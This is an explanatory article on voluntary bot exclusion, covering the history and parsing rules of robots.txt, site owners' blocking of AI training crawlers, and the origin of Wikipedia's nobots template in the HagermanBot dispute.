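# Voluntary compliance as a control on bots: robots.txt, Wikipedia's nobots tag and other opt-outs

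## What exclusion rules are and where they came from

An exclusion rule is a machine-readable request that automated programs stay away from a web page, a part of a site or the whole of it. Most such rules sit in a text file named robots.txt, which anyone can read by adding /robots.txt to a site's address. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed the format in 1994. A short file looks like this:

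```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /tmp/
```

GPTBot is the program OpenAI uses to collect web pages for training its models. The site's owner uses the first two lines to ask GPTBot to fetch nothing, since a lone slash covers every address on the site. The star stands for every program the file does not name, and the owner asks those programs only to skip addresses beginning with /tmp/.

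Wikipedia has a similar notice: editors can add the tag `{{nobots}}` to a page's source text to ask bots not to edit that page. The request doesn't apply to programs that only download the page.

### Clients, servers and bots

Every visit to a web page is an exchange between two programs, a client and a server. The client, which may be a browser or a bot, sends a request containing the page's address and a line of text called the user agent, which gives the client's name. The server, a program on the machine that holds the site, sends back the page or an error code. *RFC 9309*, the current technical standard for robots.txt, lets crawlers set their own names. It recommends only that the name site owners write in their robots.txt files also appear in the user agent.

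A bot is a program that requests or edits pages without a person deciding each action. A crawler is a bot that downloads a page, then the pages it links to, and then the pages those link to, and so on. Early writers called it a "robot", "spider" or "wanderer". Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, disliked the last two because they suggest that the program travels, when it actually stays on one system and sends requests from there. An editing bot also sends changed text back for the server to save, for example to repair a broken link on a wiki. The operator is the person or company that runs a bot and is responsible for it.

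Adding a rule to robots.txt does not change how the server answers requests. If OpenAI's programmers had never written code to read the file, a server with the four lines above would still send GPTBot every page it requested. The rule takes effect only because the bot's author wrote code that downloads the file, finds the lines that apply and removes the disallowed addresses from the list of pages to fetch. The nobots tag depends on the same kind of code in editing bots. Compliance is voluntary because only the bot's author can make the rule take effect.

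*A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (Web Robots Pages, 1994), the original specification, says that nobody enforces robots.txt. It describes the file as "a common facility the majority of robot authors offer the WWW community", so the system depends on the people who write the bots. Koster and colleagues took the same position 28 years later, writing that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Compliance is voluntary in the sense that a rule takes effect only if the bot follows it, but an operator may still have pressing reasons to comply, such as a wiki's conditions for approving bots or the prospect of a lawsuit.

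### Koster's proposal

Web server operators were complaining about crawlers before any standard existed for turning them away. In *WWW robots should be identified*, Putz (1993) asked anyone running a robot to publish its network address, so that Xerox PARC could separate visits by programs from visits by people in its server statistics. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) urged anyone planning to write a robot to ask whether they needed one.

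Web servers of the time were easily overloaded. When Koster simulated 20 simultaneous downloads from his own server, it slowed to a crawl within minutes. In the week he wrote the paper, a robot made 170 requests in quick succession and crashed a server that had run well for weeks. *The text file that runs the internet* (Pierce, 2024) recounts that many people hosted sites at home, where a few overactive robots could break things and drive up the phone bill. Besides overloading servers, the Web Robots Pages mention robots that fetched the same files repeatedly, descended into very deep trees of virtual pages, or triggered scripts with side effects, such as voting.

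Charles Stross, the science-fiction novelist, claims to have provoked the creation of robots.txt. In a comment under filthy light thief's *Can't we talk to the humans and work together?* (2017), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, Stross described writing a crawler in 1993 to learn the programming language Perl. Every test run began at the same address. Stross's employer had a 64-kilobit line, and the crawler saturated the 14.4-kilobit line of the company at the other end. A few days later the administrator there sent an angry email proposing a simple protocol, in which a crawler would look for a file named robots.txt and fetch nothing under the paths it listed. The administrator threatened to complain to Stross's boss if the crawler didn't comply. By Stross's account, the same administrator then turned the protocol into the standard.

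The story is plausible, but it was recalled 24 years after the event, and one detail doesn't fit well with other accounts. Pierce reports that the file was first called RobotsNotWanted.txt and that members of a mailing list shortened the name in 1994. Koster's writings from the period describe several incidents with several robots, so Stross's crawler may have been the final trigger or just one of many.

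Koster (1994) made the proposal on 25 February 1994 in *Important*, a message to www-talk, the main mailing list for the web's developers. He announced a page with a code of practice for robot authors, a list of all known robots and a draft standard. The scheme would let server maintainers indicate whether they wanted robots on their sites and, if so, where. It required no change to servers, clients or the protocol between them, and Koster promised only "a partial solution". He expected no fundamental problems because the major robot writers were in favour.

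Robot authors and other interested people then worked out the syntax on their own mailing list and reached a consensus on 30 June. Three days later Koster announced the result in *ANNOUNCE* (1994), adding that most robots in operation already used the standard or would support it soon. (He dated his first proposal to "last year", which is either a slip or a sign of an earlier version, and an earlier version would fit Stross's chronology.) The operators of the early search engines WebCrawler, Lycos and AltaVista complied.

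For the next quarter of a century robots.txt had no official standing. In 2019 Google proposed it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, and the task force issued it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. Koster and three Google employees wrote the document, which specifies the file's grammar, how to handle errors and how long a crawler may rely on a saved copy. Illyes, one of the three, writes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that over four billion hosts use it and that it runs on an "honor system". Illyes adds that "we will always have firewalls" for crawlers whose operators do not respect it.

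### Why asking was enough

In 1994 there were few enough crawlers for one person to list. In June 1995, someone on the www-talk mailing list wondered whether anyone kept track of them all. Koster (1995) replied that he did, and that he knew of at least two missing from his page.

Robot authors also shared mailing lists with the people whose servers they visited, and a careless plan could draw public criticism. Connolly's *No Nasty Robots!* (1994) quotes an exchange in which Nick Arnett announced that an indexing program would hit people's servers "fairly hard", and Roy Fielding called this "just plain irresponsible". Koster wrote of "considerable public pressure" to comply with the standard, and said that persuasion had led at least some authors to cancel the release of crawlers meant for ordinary users. The threat in Stross's story is another example of such pressure, and it could work because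 the administrator had been able to find out whose crawler it was and where that person worked.

Compliance was also easy and useful for crawler operators. It took one extra download per site and kept the crawler away from pages that were no use to it. The sample file in the 1994 standard, for example, excludes a map that generates endless addresses and a folder of documents that will soon be deleted. Site owners mostly wanted crawlers to visit because search engines brought them customers, according to O'Reilly's *The Robot Exclusion Standard*, an appendix to a programming book. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, calls this the web's "unwritten bargain", in which sites admitted crawlers and search engines sent visitors back.

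None of these conditions was guaranteed to last. In 1995, Koster expected that more robots would appear as the web grew and that some would behave badly.

### From sparing servers to refusing AI training

A site owner who writes a rule against AI training asks much more of crawler operators than Koster did. In 1994 the typical rule covered pages that a crawler was better off skipping. A rule against training covers the articles themselves, which are what the operator wants, and the operator gains nothing by complying.

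Site owners also get less from the bargain than they once did. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for more than a fifth of the web, publishes the number of pages each platform's crawlers request for every visitor the platform sends to a site. According to Chowdhury, in mid-2026 this was about five for Google, near 190 for the AI search company Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic. Both sources have a stake in the issue, since Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers and Chowdhury is arguing for a protocol of his own. The ratios also probably overstate the imbalance, because visits that start in a phone app often arrive without a record of where they came from. But missing records alone are unlikely to explain a gap of two orders of magnitude between search and the AI companies' crawlers.

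Site owners began to react in August 2023, when OpenAI published GPTBot's name and instructions for refusing it. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, traced the response in the HTTP Archive, which records the pages and robots.txt files of millions of sites every month. The number of sites with rules for GPTBot rose from zero to almost 125,000 in August, 299,000 in September and 578,000 by November. Fewer sites had rules for other companies' crawlers. Anthropic's ClaudeBot first appeared in December 2023, in the files of 2,382 sites.

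The sites that objected were often the ones with the most valuable text. Chowdhury cites an audit in which Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains behind three large training datasets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in those datasets that was under restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained domains. News publishers went furthest. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared over 3,000 reputable news sites with several hundred that a media-rating organisation had marked as unreliable. The share of reputable sites refusing at least one AI crawler more than doubled in under two years, while the share of unreliable sites doing so hardly changed. When a reputable site's file named an AI crawler, it closed the entire site to that crawler 98.4%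 of the time, whereas Koster's examples had mostly blocked a folder or two.

No single number describes the web today, because the surveys cover different sets of sites, and some count sites that name a bot while others count sites that refuse one. Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) covers the web at large, again using HTTP Archive data. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers popular landing pages, and Zyte sells web scraping. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, who run a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, published the most recent figures in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). They drew a random sample of young software and finance companies and got usable results for 569 sites.

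| Sites | Date | What the survey counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web at large (desktop) | 2025 | File names GPTBot | 4.5% (2.9% in 2024) | Web Almanac |
| Web at large (desktop) | 2025 | File names ClaudeBot | 3.6% (1.9% in 2024) | Web Almanac |
| 1,000 most popular sites | July 2025 | File names GPTBot | almost 21% | Calvano |
| Reputable news sites | May 2025 | File refuses at least one AI crawler | nearly 60% (23% in September 2023) | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
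| Misinformation sites | May 2025 | File refuses at least one AI crawler | under 10% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Top landing pages | 2026 | File refuses an AI crawler by name | 12.7% | Zyte |
| Startup sites | October 2026 | File names an AI crawler | 17.9% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Startup sites | October 2026 | File refuses an AI training crawler | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |

The HTTP Archive counts record which crawlers a site's file names, so they give an upper limit on how many sites refuse a given crawler by name. The true number could be well below that limit, because an owner can also name a crawler in order to let it in. The two startup rows show the difference, with 98 files naming GPTBot and only 11 sites refusing it. Most of these companies want AI systems to find them. Among news sites, naming a crawler almost always means refusing it.

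Not every rule reflects a decision by the site's owner. Calvano notes that Cloudflare and the website builder Squarespace appear to add AI crawlers to their customers' files automatically. Owners who write their own files have to keep up with new names, and most name only the best-known crawlers. Koster could keep the whole list of crawlers on one page, whereas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected 63 user agents for AI services alone. If an owner added GPTBot in the autumn of 2023 and never updated the file again, it has no rule for crawlers that came later unless a wildcard (*) line covers them.

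## How a crawler reads and applies robots.txt

Until 2022, crawler developers learned what each line of robots.txt meant from Koster's short 1994 description and the big search engines' help pages. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, then turned the convention into a procedure that programmers can implement step by step.

The standard uses capitalized words to show how binding each of these steps is. A conforming crawler has to obey a MUST, needs a good reason to depart from a SHOULD, and can treat a MAY as optional.

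### Finding and downloading the file

The crawler first works out the address of the robots.txt file. It keeps the scheme (http or https), host name and any port number from the address of the page it wants, and replaces the rest with /robots.txt. For a page at shop.example.com/shoes/red.html, the file is at shop.example.com/robots.txt.

Each robots.txt file covers one combination of scheme, host and port. According to Google's documentation, the rules at example.com/robots.txt don't apply to www.example.com, and a file on the http version of a site doesn't cover the https version. A company that keeps its shop, blog and help pages on three subdomains needs three files. Crawlers don't look for the file in folders, so a person who controls only example.com/maria/ has nowhere to put one that crawlers will read.

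The server answers the request for robots.txt with a three-digit status code, and the crawler's next step depends on that code. Two large operators, Google and the Russian search engine Yandex, handle failed requests differently, as shown in Google's help page on fetching errors and Yandex's *Using robots.txt*.

| Server's answer | RFC 9309 | Google | Yandex |
|---|---|---|---|
| File delivered (200) | Follow every rule the crawler can parse | Same | Same |
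| Redirect (300–399) | Follow at least five in a row; after that the crawler may treat the file as missing | Follows at least five, then treats the file as missing | Follows a redirect to another robots.txt file |
| File unavailable (400–499) | The crawler may fetch anything | Fetches anything, unless the code is 429 ("too many requests") | Treats the site as open |
| Server error (500–599) | The crawler must fetch nothing; after about 30 days it may treat the file as missing | Stops for 12 hours, then uses the last good copy for up to 30 days | Treats the site as open |

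The most familiar code in the 400s is 404, "not found", which usually means that the owner has posted no robots.txt file. Under the standard, a crawler may then crawl the site. But the same range includes 403, "forbidden", which is odd to treat as permission. Illyes had received complaints that Googlebot, Google's main crawler, was disregarding rules. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Will Ignore Robots.txt Rules If It Serves A 4xx Status Code* (2023) reports his explanation that Googlebot treats a file sent with a 403 code as missing and ignores its contents. An owner can easily cause this by accident. If a firewall answers an unwelcome crawler with 403 and also covers robots.txt, a crawler that follows the standard may fetch whatever the firewall leaves open.

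If a request for robots.txt returns a server error, the crawler can't tell whether the site has rules, so the standard requires it to assume the whole site is off limits. Illyes defended this in Search Engine Roundtable's *500/503 HTTP Status Code On Robots.txt Can Remove Your Site*, arguing that it would do more harm to crawl "as if everything was allowed". A robots.txt file that keeps returning errors will eventually get the site removed from Google's results, even if every other page works. Google relaxes the rule after 12 hours by using an old copy of the file. The standard's passage on server errors doesn't provide for doing this so early, but its passage on caching seems to allow it.

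Yandex has the opposite policy. It considers a site open for indexing unless the server delivers robots.txt with a 200 code, directly or after a redirect. Suppose a site refuses all crawlers, and a fault makes its robots.txt return an error while the other pages still load. According to the two companies, Googlebot would stay away, but Yandex's crawler could start fetching pages.

A crawler keeps a copy of robots.txt instead of downloading it again before every page. It should not use that copy for more than 24 hours unless the file becomes unreachable, so a new rule can take a day to take effect. Search Engine Roundtable describes a technician who wanted to upload one robots.txt file in the morning to block Googlebot from a large site and another in the afternoon to let it back in. John Mueller of Google called this a bad idea because the file can be cached for up to 24 hours. He recommended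 having the server return a 503 or 429 status code when its load needs to be reduced. Google's crawlers slow down in response to either code, according to Google's page on status codes.

A crawler may also limit how much of the file it reads, but it must read at least the first 500 kibibytes, which is room for tens of thousands of short rules. Google ignores anything beyond that point. Yandex ignores all the rules in a file of more than 500 KB, because it treats the file like one it couldn't fetch.

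### Choosing a group and matching a path

The rules in the file come in groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, which name the crawlers it covers, followed by Allow and Disallow lines. The first User-agent line after a rule starts the next group. The crawler ignores blank lines and comments (marked with #). It also skips any line it can't parse and uses the rest.

The crawler then looks for its own name in the file, ignoring case. If several groups name it, it merges their rules. If no group names it, it uses the group marked with a star. If there is no star group, it may fetch anything. A crawler that finds its own name ignores the star group, which is easy to overlook when writing a file.

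Crawler names can contain only letters, hyphens and underscores, but some operators have chosen names that break this rule. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 names connected with AI, including AI2Bot, which contains a digit, and Kangaroo Bot, which contains a space. A strict parser might not recognise a line addressed to either.

Within its group, the crawler compares each rule's path with the address it plans to request, character by character from the start. `Disallow: /fish` covers `/fish`, `/fish.html` and `/fishing/boats` because all three begin with `/fish`. It doesn't cover `/Fish` because paths are case-sensitive. In a rule's path, a star stands for any run of characters and a dollar sign marks the end of the address, so `Disallow: /*.pdf$` covers every address that ends in `.pdf`.

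If several rules match a page's URL, the crawler follows the longest one. If an Allow and a Disallow rule are equally long, it should follow the Allow rule. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page. The order of the rules doesn't matter.

Consider a site with this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/press/
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Allow: /archive/
Disallow: /archive/press/
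```

Suppose a robots.txt file has one group of rules for ExampleBot and another for `*`, which covers any crawler the file doesn't name. ExampleBot follows only the rules in its own group. OtherBot has no group of its own, so it follows the rules under `*`.

| Page | OtherBot | ExampleBot |
|---|---|---|
| /archive/1998.html | Skips it: only `Disallow: /archive/` matches | Fetches it: only `Allow: /archive/` matches |
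| /archive/press/launch.html | Fetches it: `Allow: /archive/press/` (15 characters) beats `Disallow: /archive/` (9) | Skips it: `Disallow: /archive/press/` (15) beats `Allow: /archive/` (9) |
| /drafts/plan.html | Skips it: `Disallow: /drafts/` matches | Fetches it: no rule in its group matches |

The owner probably didn't intend the last result. Someone who writes `Disallow: /drafts/` under `User-agent: *` most likely wants every crawler to stay out of the drafts, but giving ExampleBot its own group exempts it from that rule. To keep ExampleBot out, the owner has to repeat the line in ExampleBot's group.

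Other mistakes have larger effects. Because # starts a comment, a crawler reads `Disallow: /#` as `Disallow: /`, and Yandex's *Disallow and Allow directives* warns that this line blocks crawling of the whole site. Liu and colleagues examined the robots.txt files of about 40,000 popular sites and found mistakes in roughly 1% of them, such as paths without an opening slash or commands that don't exist.

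Programmers can also make mistakes with robots.txt, even when they study it closely and have no motive to ignore its rules. Liu and colleagues estimated that the parser Longpre's team wrote for its audit of AI training data misread about 10% of files. It mishandled groups and was sensitive to capitals in the User-agent line, so it missed many Disallow rules. The error would have made restrictions look rarer than they were, so it doesn't undermine the audit's finding that they rose steeply. Longpre's team has since corrected the parser.

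### Where obedient crawlers still disagree

Support for wildcards used to depend on the crawler. Google's *Using a robots.txt file* (2006) described the star in paths as an extension of the standard that other bots might not follow. Two years later, Google (2008) listed Allow and the dollar sign among the features it supported. RFC 9309 makes all three compulsory, but old software may still lack them. A crawler without wildcard support reads `Disallow: /*.pdf$` literally, so it looks for paths that begin with `/*.pdf$`, finds none, and downloads every PDF on the site.

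Even two up-to-date crawlers can differ on which rule is the longest match. Suppose the rules are `Allow: /page` and `Disallow: /*.ph`, and a crawler is about to fetch /page.php5. Google counts the characters in each rule, gets five for both, and breaks the tie by applying the Allow rule. But Koster and colleagues define the most specific match as "the match that has the most octets" (bytes), which a programmer could take to mean the part of the address that each rule covers. On that reading, the Disallow rule covers eight characters, /page.ph, and the Allow rule covers five, so the crawler skips the page. Yandex also sorts rules by length, so the large search engines probably agree in practice.

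Yandex departs from the standard in smaller ways. It tells site owners in its help pages not to leave blank lines inside a group, although RFC 9309 allows them. It also says there that its robots treat crawler names as case-sensitive, which RFC 9309 forbids.

The best-known disagreement is over Crawl-delay, a line that isn't in the standard. A site owner writes `Crawl-delay: 10` to ask a crawler to wait ten seconds between requests. This is close to what Koster wanted robots.txt for in 1994, since it protects the server without blocking any pages.

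Google has never supported Crawl-delay. When the company published its parser's code, people asked why it didn't handle Crawl-delay. Google (2019) replied that the draft standard lets any crawler add lines of its own, even "unicorns: allowed", and that it had included only one such line, Sitemap, as an illustration. Sitemap gives the location of a list of the site's pages. A few months later, Mueller and Frédéric Dubut, of Microsoft's search engine Bing, explained their companies' positions on Twitter, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Does Not Support Crawl Delay But Bing Does* (2019) quotes both.

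According to *What is Crawl Delay?* by Rank Math, which sells search-optimisation software, Bing follows the Crawl-delay line in robots.txt even if the site's owner has chosen a different speed in Bing's own settings. A participant in a thread on the developer site of Drupal, a widely used program for running websites, was weighing whether to keep Crawl-delay in the default file and noted that Bing calls a ten-second delay "extremely slow". A crawler that waits ten seconds between requests can fetch at most 8,640 pages a day, which is plenty for a small site but very little for a large shop.

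Yandex used to support Crawl-delay, but its list of changes for February 2018 announces a "Crawl rate" tool as the replacement. An earlier version of Yandex's *Using robots.txt* still included the Crawl-delay line but recommended the tool, and the current version leaves the line out. According to Yandex's *The site crawl rate*, owners now set the rate with a slider in Yandex's console for site owners, separately for the main domain and each subdomain. This works for Yandex, but it gives up the main convenience of robots.txt, which lets an owner post one notice for every crawler without having an account with each operator.

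A Crawl-delay line can also change the meaning of the lines around it. Liu and colleagues give this file as an example:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 5

User-agent: GoogleBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /z/
```

The owner seems to want Googlebot on most of the site and all other crawlers off it. A parser that supports Crawl-delay, which is meant to slow crawlers down, counts it as a rule, so the GoogleBot line starts a new group and the ban on other crawlers holds. Google's parser ignores the Crawl-delay line, so the second star line and the GoogleBot line form one group. A crawler that uses this parser and isn't named in the file then combines `Disallow: /` from the first group with `Allow: /` from the last. Both paths are one character long, and Allow takes precedence when lengths are equal, so the crawler may fetch everything outside /z/. Google's reading is correct,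 because under the standard extra lines must not interfere with the grouping, but it lets in the crawlers the owner seems to have wanted to keep out.

Most files avoid these problems because they use little beyond user-agent, allow and disallow lines. Google engineers recently counted how often each kind of line appears in the HTTP Archive's collection of robots.txt files. Search Engine Journal quotes Illyes as saying that after those three "the drop is extremely drastic".

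### Keeping a page out of search results

Robots.txt controls only whether a crawler fetches a page, so it can't hide the page from search results, though owners often use it for that. Google and Yandex both warn that a search engine can find a disallowed page's address through links on other sites and list it without a description. According to Google's help page, most people who ask about blocking files want to keep them out of search results and aren't worried about crawling.

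The instruction for that purpose is noindex, and an owner can give it in two ways. One is a robots meta tag, a line in the page's HTML code:

```
<meta name="robots" content="noindex">
```

A site can also set noindex in an X-Robots-Tag header, which the server sends along with the file. This works well for PDFs and images, which have no HTML to put a tag in. Obeying noindex is voluntary too.

Both forms of noindex, the tag and the header, arrive with the page, so a crawler can't read them until it has requested the page. An owner trying to hide a page may add noindex and also disallow the page in robots.txt, but a compliant crawler then won't request the page or read the noindex. Yandex's documentation confirms that the tag and the header have no effect on a page that robots.txt prohibits. The address can stay in the search results indefinitely. To remove it, the owner has to delete the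 Disallow line so that the crawler can read the noindex.

Some owners have tried to avoid this problem by putting a noindex line in robots.txt, but Google never documented such a line. *Robots.txt*, the Japanese version of Google's 2019 post about its parser, lists noindex, nofollow and Crawl-delay as rules outside the draft standard. Owners therefore have to choose, for each page, between blocking the crawler's visit and controlling whether the page appears in search.

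### Who is able to write a rule

People can set rules in robots.txt only if they can put the file at the top of the site. Many people whose work is on the web can't do that, or don't know that the file exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, most of whom earn money from it. More than 97% wanted some way of blocking AI crawlers, but 59% (119 people) had never heard of robots.txt.

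Only 38 of the artists knew about robots.txt and had a personal website, and 27 of those had never used the file. The most common reason they gave was that they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file's contents.

Lack of motivation doesn't explain these numbers, since 83% of the artists in the same survey had already done something to protect themselves against AI. Of those, 71% used Glaze, a program that subtly alters images so that AI models have trouble imitating the artist's style. That is about 120 people, as many as had never heard of robots.txt. Such high use of Glaze also suggests that the sample isn't typical. The researchers, two of whom helped create Glaze, recruited through artists' own networks, so they probably reached people who were unusually worried about AI. Artists in general may know even less about robots.txt.

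The researchers gave the 119 a short explanation of the file, and 75% of them then said that they would be likely to use it. They had few illusions about it, with 77% doubting that AI companies would comply. One artist asked why companies that copyright doesn't stop would respect "a polite notice on a website". (The researchers' own tests of crawlers gave a better picture of the large companies than the artists expected.)

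Liu and colleagues collected 1,182 artists' websites from the member lists of two American associations to find out what artists can do. Most of the sites ran on commercial hosting services, so the researchers opened accounts with the eight most common ones and looked for a way to change robots.txt.

| Host | What the customer can change in robots.txt | Artists' sites refusing an AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
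| Squarespace | One switch for AI crawlers, another for search engines | 17% |
| ArtStation | Nothing | 0% |
| Wix (paid) | Everything | 0% |
| Wix (free) | Nothing | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | A switch for search engines only | 0% |
| Weebly | A switch for search engines only | 0% |
| Shopify | Nothing | 0% |
| Carbonmade | Nothing | 100% |

On most of these services, the host writes the robots.txt file. Every Carbonmade site blocked GPTBot and CCBot, the crawler of the web archive Common Crawl, because the company's default file blocked both. Every ArtStation site allowed them because of that company's default, although ArtStation is a portfolio site for artists and was one of the two most popular hosts in the sample. Paid Wix customers could edit the file freely, but none had done so. The researchers tried editing it and found the interface confusing.

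Squarespace offers the best test of what artists do when refusing crawlers is easy, because its customers can do it with one click. Of the 293 artists who used Squarespace, 49 (the 17% in the table) had switched the option on. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the 75% who said they would probably use robots.txt. The two figures describe different people, and the 75% had just read an explanation of the file, so the gap overstates how many artists fail to act on their wishes. Still, the gap is large. The researchers' explanation is that many customers don't know about the switch or don't understand it, which fits with how few of the surveyed artists had heard of robots.txt.

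The switch also blocks less than Squarespace's description suggests. Squarespace told customers "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", without mentioning robots.txt or naming any crawler. At the time of the study, the switch added a group of ten crawler names to robots.txt, followed by `Disallow: /`. The list included anthropic-ai and Claude-Web, for which the researchers found no documentation from Anthropic, but not ClaudeBot, which Anthropic does document. Unless the star group disallowed the whole site, ClaudeBot could still crawl the site of an artist who had turned the switch on and comply with the standard.

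A missing rule is therefore weak evidence that the person who made the work agreed to crawling. Except after a server error, the standard allows crawling by default. That made sense when the people who ran servers also wrote the pages on them and could add rules themselves. An ArtStation user who objects to crawling can't say so in robots.txt, so a crawler treats that user's pages the same as those of someone who welcomes it. Even artists who run their own servers can set rules only for the copies they host. If a fan reposts a drawing on a social network, crawlers that fetch it there will follow the network's robots.txt.

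## How Wikipedia's nobots template works

Anyone who can edit a Wikipedia page can add the nobots tag to it, whereas an artist on ArtStation can't add a line to the site's robots.txt file. Wikipedians devised the tag in December 2006, after a quarrel over a bot that signed other people's comments. *The Lives of Bots*, Geiger's chapter in Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011), tells the story and quotes many of the messages.

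### The quarrel over HagermanBot

Wikipedians discuss articles on talk pages, which work like any other wiki page. People comment by editing the page and typing at the bottom, and the software doesn't attach their names. By custom, they end a comment with four tildes, which the software turns into a linked username and the time. Many people left the tildes out, so readers had to search the page's history to find out who had written what. Some editors added the missing details by hand. One of them, ZeroOne, suggested that a bot could do it, but the discussion petered out.

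An editor called Hagerman wrote such a bot, perhaps without knowing about the suggestion. On 1 December 2006 he asked for permission from the Bot Approvals Group, the volunteers who decide which bots may run on the English Wikipedia. A member named Tawker, the only other person to take part, asked for a demonstration and some technical details, then approved the bot about a day later.

HagermanBot started running just after midnight on 3 December. It signed 790 comments on its first day and made a little over 5,000 edits in the next five days. By the end of the month it had outpaced every human editor and almost every other bot.

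Some people complained that HagermanBot signed their comments before they had a chance to, and one found its notes "embarrassing". Another user, Sensemaker, signed his comments by typing "-Sensemaker", without the tildes that add a timestamp. The bot didn't count this as a signature, so it added its own note, which he usually deleted. After this had happened about a dozen times, he wrote to Hagerman and asked, "How do I make it stop?"

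Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to leave Sensemaker out, and changed the code 15 minutes later. Another editor, Fyslee, objected that readers need to know when each comment was written, and that Sensemaker's signature didn't show this. Hagerman agreed and put Sensemaker back in. Sensemaker complained in an unsigned comment, which HagermanBot signed. He then asked the Bot Approvals Group to require an opt-out, protesting that Hagerman could "force something upon people who expressly ask to be excluded".

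Under Wikipedia's signature guideline, people were supposed to sign their comments. Editors had long added missing signatures without trouble, and the group had approved the bot. Hagerman's supporters therefore argued that anyone who disagreed should get the guideline changed. Hagerman had built in two markers that made the bot skip a piece of text, but he meant them for banners and other notices that aren't comments. He begged people not to use them to escape the guideline.

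The critics replied that a guideline leaves room for exceptions that a bot doesn't allow. A person who fixes a few signatures, sometimes days late, treats people differently from a program that corrects everyone at once. On this view, Hagerman had to show that the community wanted the bot, regardless of what it thought about signatures. Sensemaker accepted that the bot might be convenient for others, but said he wouldn't impose something on Hagerman for his own convenience after Hagerman had refused it, and asked for the same courtesy. Fyslee's point about timestamps is correct but doesn't answer this objection.

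On 6 December, another editor, Rich Farmbrough, suggested letting people put their names on an opt-out list. He agreed with Hagerman's side that the guideline let people sign as they liked and let others add what was missing. But little would be lost by allowing opt-outs, since the page history records every author and time anyway. He also thought bot operators needed a "bots are better behaved than people" mentality if they wanted to avoid "botophobia". Even an operator who is in the right needs other editors to tolerate bots, and insisting on the rule against one stubborn person could turn many others against bots. Hagerman accepted the list the next day.

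Complaints kept coming, but Hagerman could now deal with them easily. When someone asked in January who had given him the right to do this, he linked to the bot's approval and invited the person to opt out. Geiger considers the opt-out list one of Hagerman's strongest defenses, because angry editors lost interest in arguing once they could exempt themselves.

Even with the list, an editor called Rory096 objected on 11 December that the bot changed people's messages without their consent "or even knowledge", and said it should work only for people who had asked for it. Like robots.txt, an opt-out list can't help people who don't know about a bot, and most would learn of this one only when it corrected them.

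### From one bot to all of them

HagermanBot's list covered only that bot. About a week after it appeared, an editor, PockingtonDan, proposed PocKleanBot, which he described as a "nag-bot". When editors flagged an article as needing cleanup, the bot would leave messages for people who had worked on it. He ran it without approval, and it was soon banned. Many editors said such a bot should message only people who had signed up. PockingtonDan replied that the bot would be useless if it couldn't send unsolicited messages.

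Farmbrough again proposed an opt-out. Separate lists and markers for every bot would have been unwieldy, so he created one tag, `{{nobots}}`, that any bot's author could support. The Bot Approvals Group would approve PocKleanBot only if it supported the tag, and PockingtonDan withdrew the bot rather than add support.

The tag remained in use after the bot that prompted it stopped running. On 18 December Hagerman announced that HagermanBot was "nobots aware", and he later coined the term "exclusion compliant" for bots that obey the tag. Two days after the announcement, the editor AzaToth applied to run AzaBot, which left messages on people's talk pages. Ram-Man, who handled the request for the approvals group, asked AzaToth to support the tag and share the code. AzaToth wrote a 75-line function in Python. Other programmers cut it to four lines and translated it into five programming languages,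 so that almost any operator could paste it into a bot.

### What the bot does with the tag

When an editor types a template's name between double curly brackets, Wikipedia's software shows the template's stored text in its place. The nobots template is empty, so readers see no change. The tag is visible only in the page's source text, where a bot has to look for it.

Bots check for the nobots template themselves because they are separate programs from Wikipedia. In *Bots, bespoke code, and the materiality of software platforms*, Geiger (2014) describes running a bot on a desktop computer in the corner of a small flat in Washington. The bot, which tracked deletion debates, stopped for good in June 2009, when Geiger moved out and unplugged the computer. Wikipedia's servers received the bot's edits the same way they receive edits from people.

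A bot that obeys the tag therefore has to read a page before saving it. The save function in *mwbot 0.7.1* (Mehta, 2021), a library for writing bots, works like this:

1. The bot's own code calls the function and hands it the new text.
2. The function downloads the existing page, or the version the bot has already been working from.
3. It searches the page for a tag and compares any names in the tag with the bot's username.
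4. If the tag excludes the bot, the function stops with an error and sends nothing. Otherwise it sends the edit to the server.

If the page doesn't exist yet, there is no tag to find, and the bot may create it.

Checking for the tag adds very little work for the operator, since most editing bots have to download a page anyway to change it. A new tag also takes effect sooner than a new line in robots.txt, because a crawler may rely on a day-old copy of that file, while an editing bot normally finds the tag the next time it reads the page.

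### Writing a tag

Farmbrough's tag refused every bot that supported it. Its later companion, `{{bots}}`, lets an editor name particular bots. Nictiz's *Sjabloon:Bots*, a copy of the English Wikipedia's documentation on the wiki of a Dutch health-data organisation, gives the full syntax. These are the main forms:

```
{{nobots}}                            no bots
{{bots}}                              all bots
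{{bots|allow=HagermanBot,AzaBot}}     only these bots
{{bots|deny=HagermanBot,AzaBot}}      all bots except these
{{bots|optout=nosource}}              no messages about missing sources
```

An editor can also write `all` or `none` in place of the names, so `deny=all` has the same effect as `{{nobots}}`. The word `allow` is easy to misread because it not only permits the listed bots but also shuts out all others.

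The table shows the intended result for three bots. HagermanBot and AzaBot obey the tag, and OldBot is an imaginary bot whose author never wrote code to check for it.

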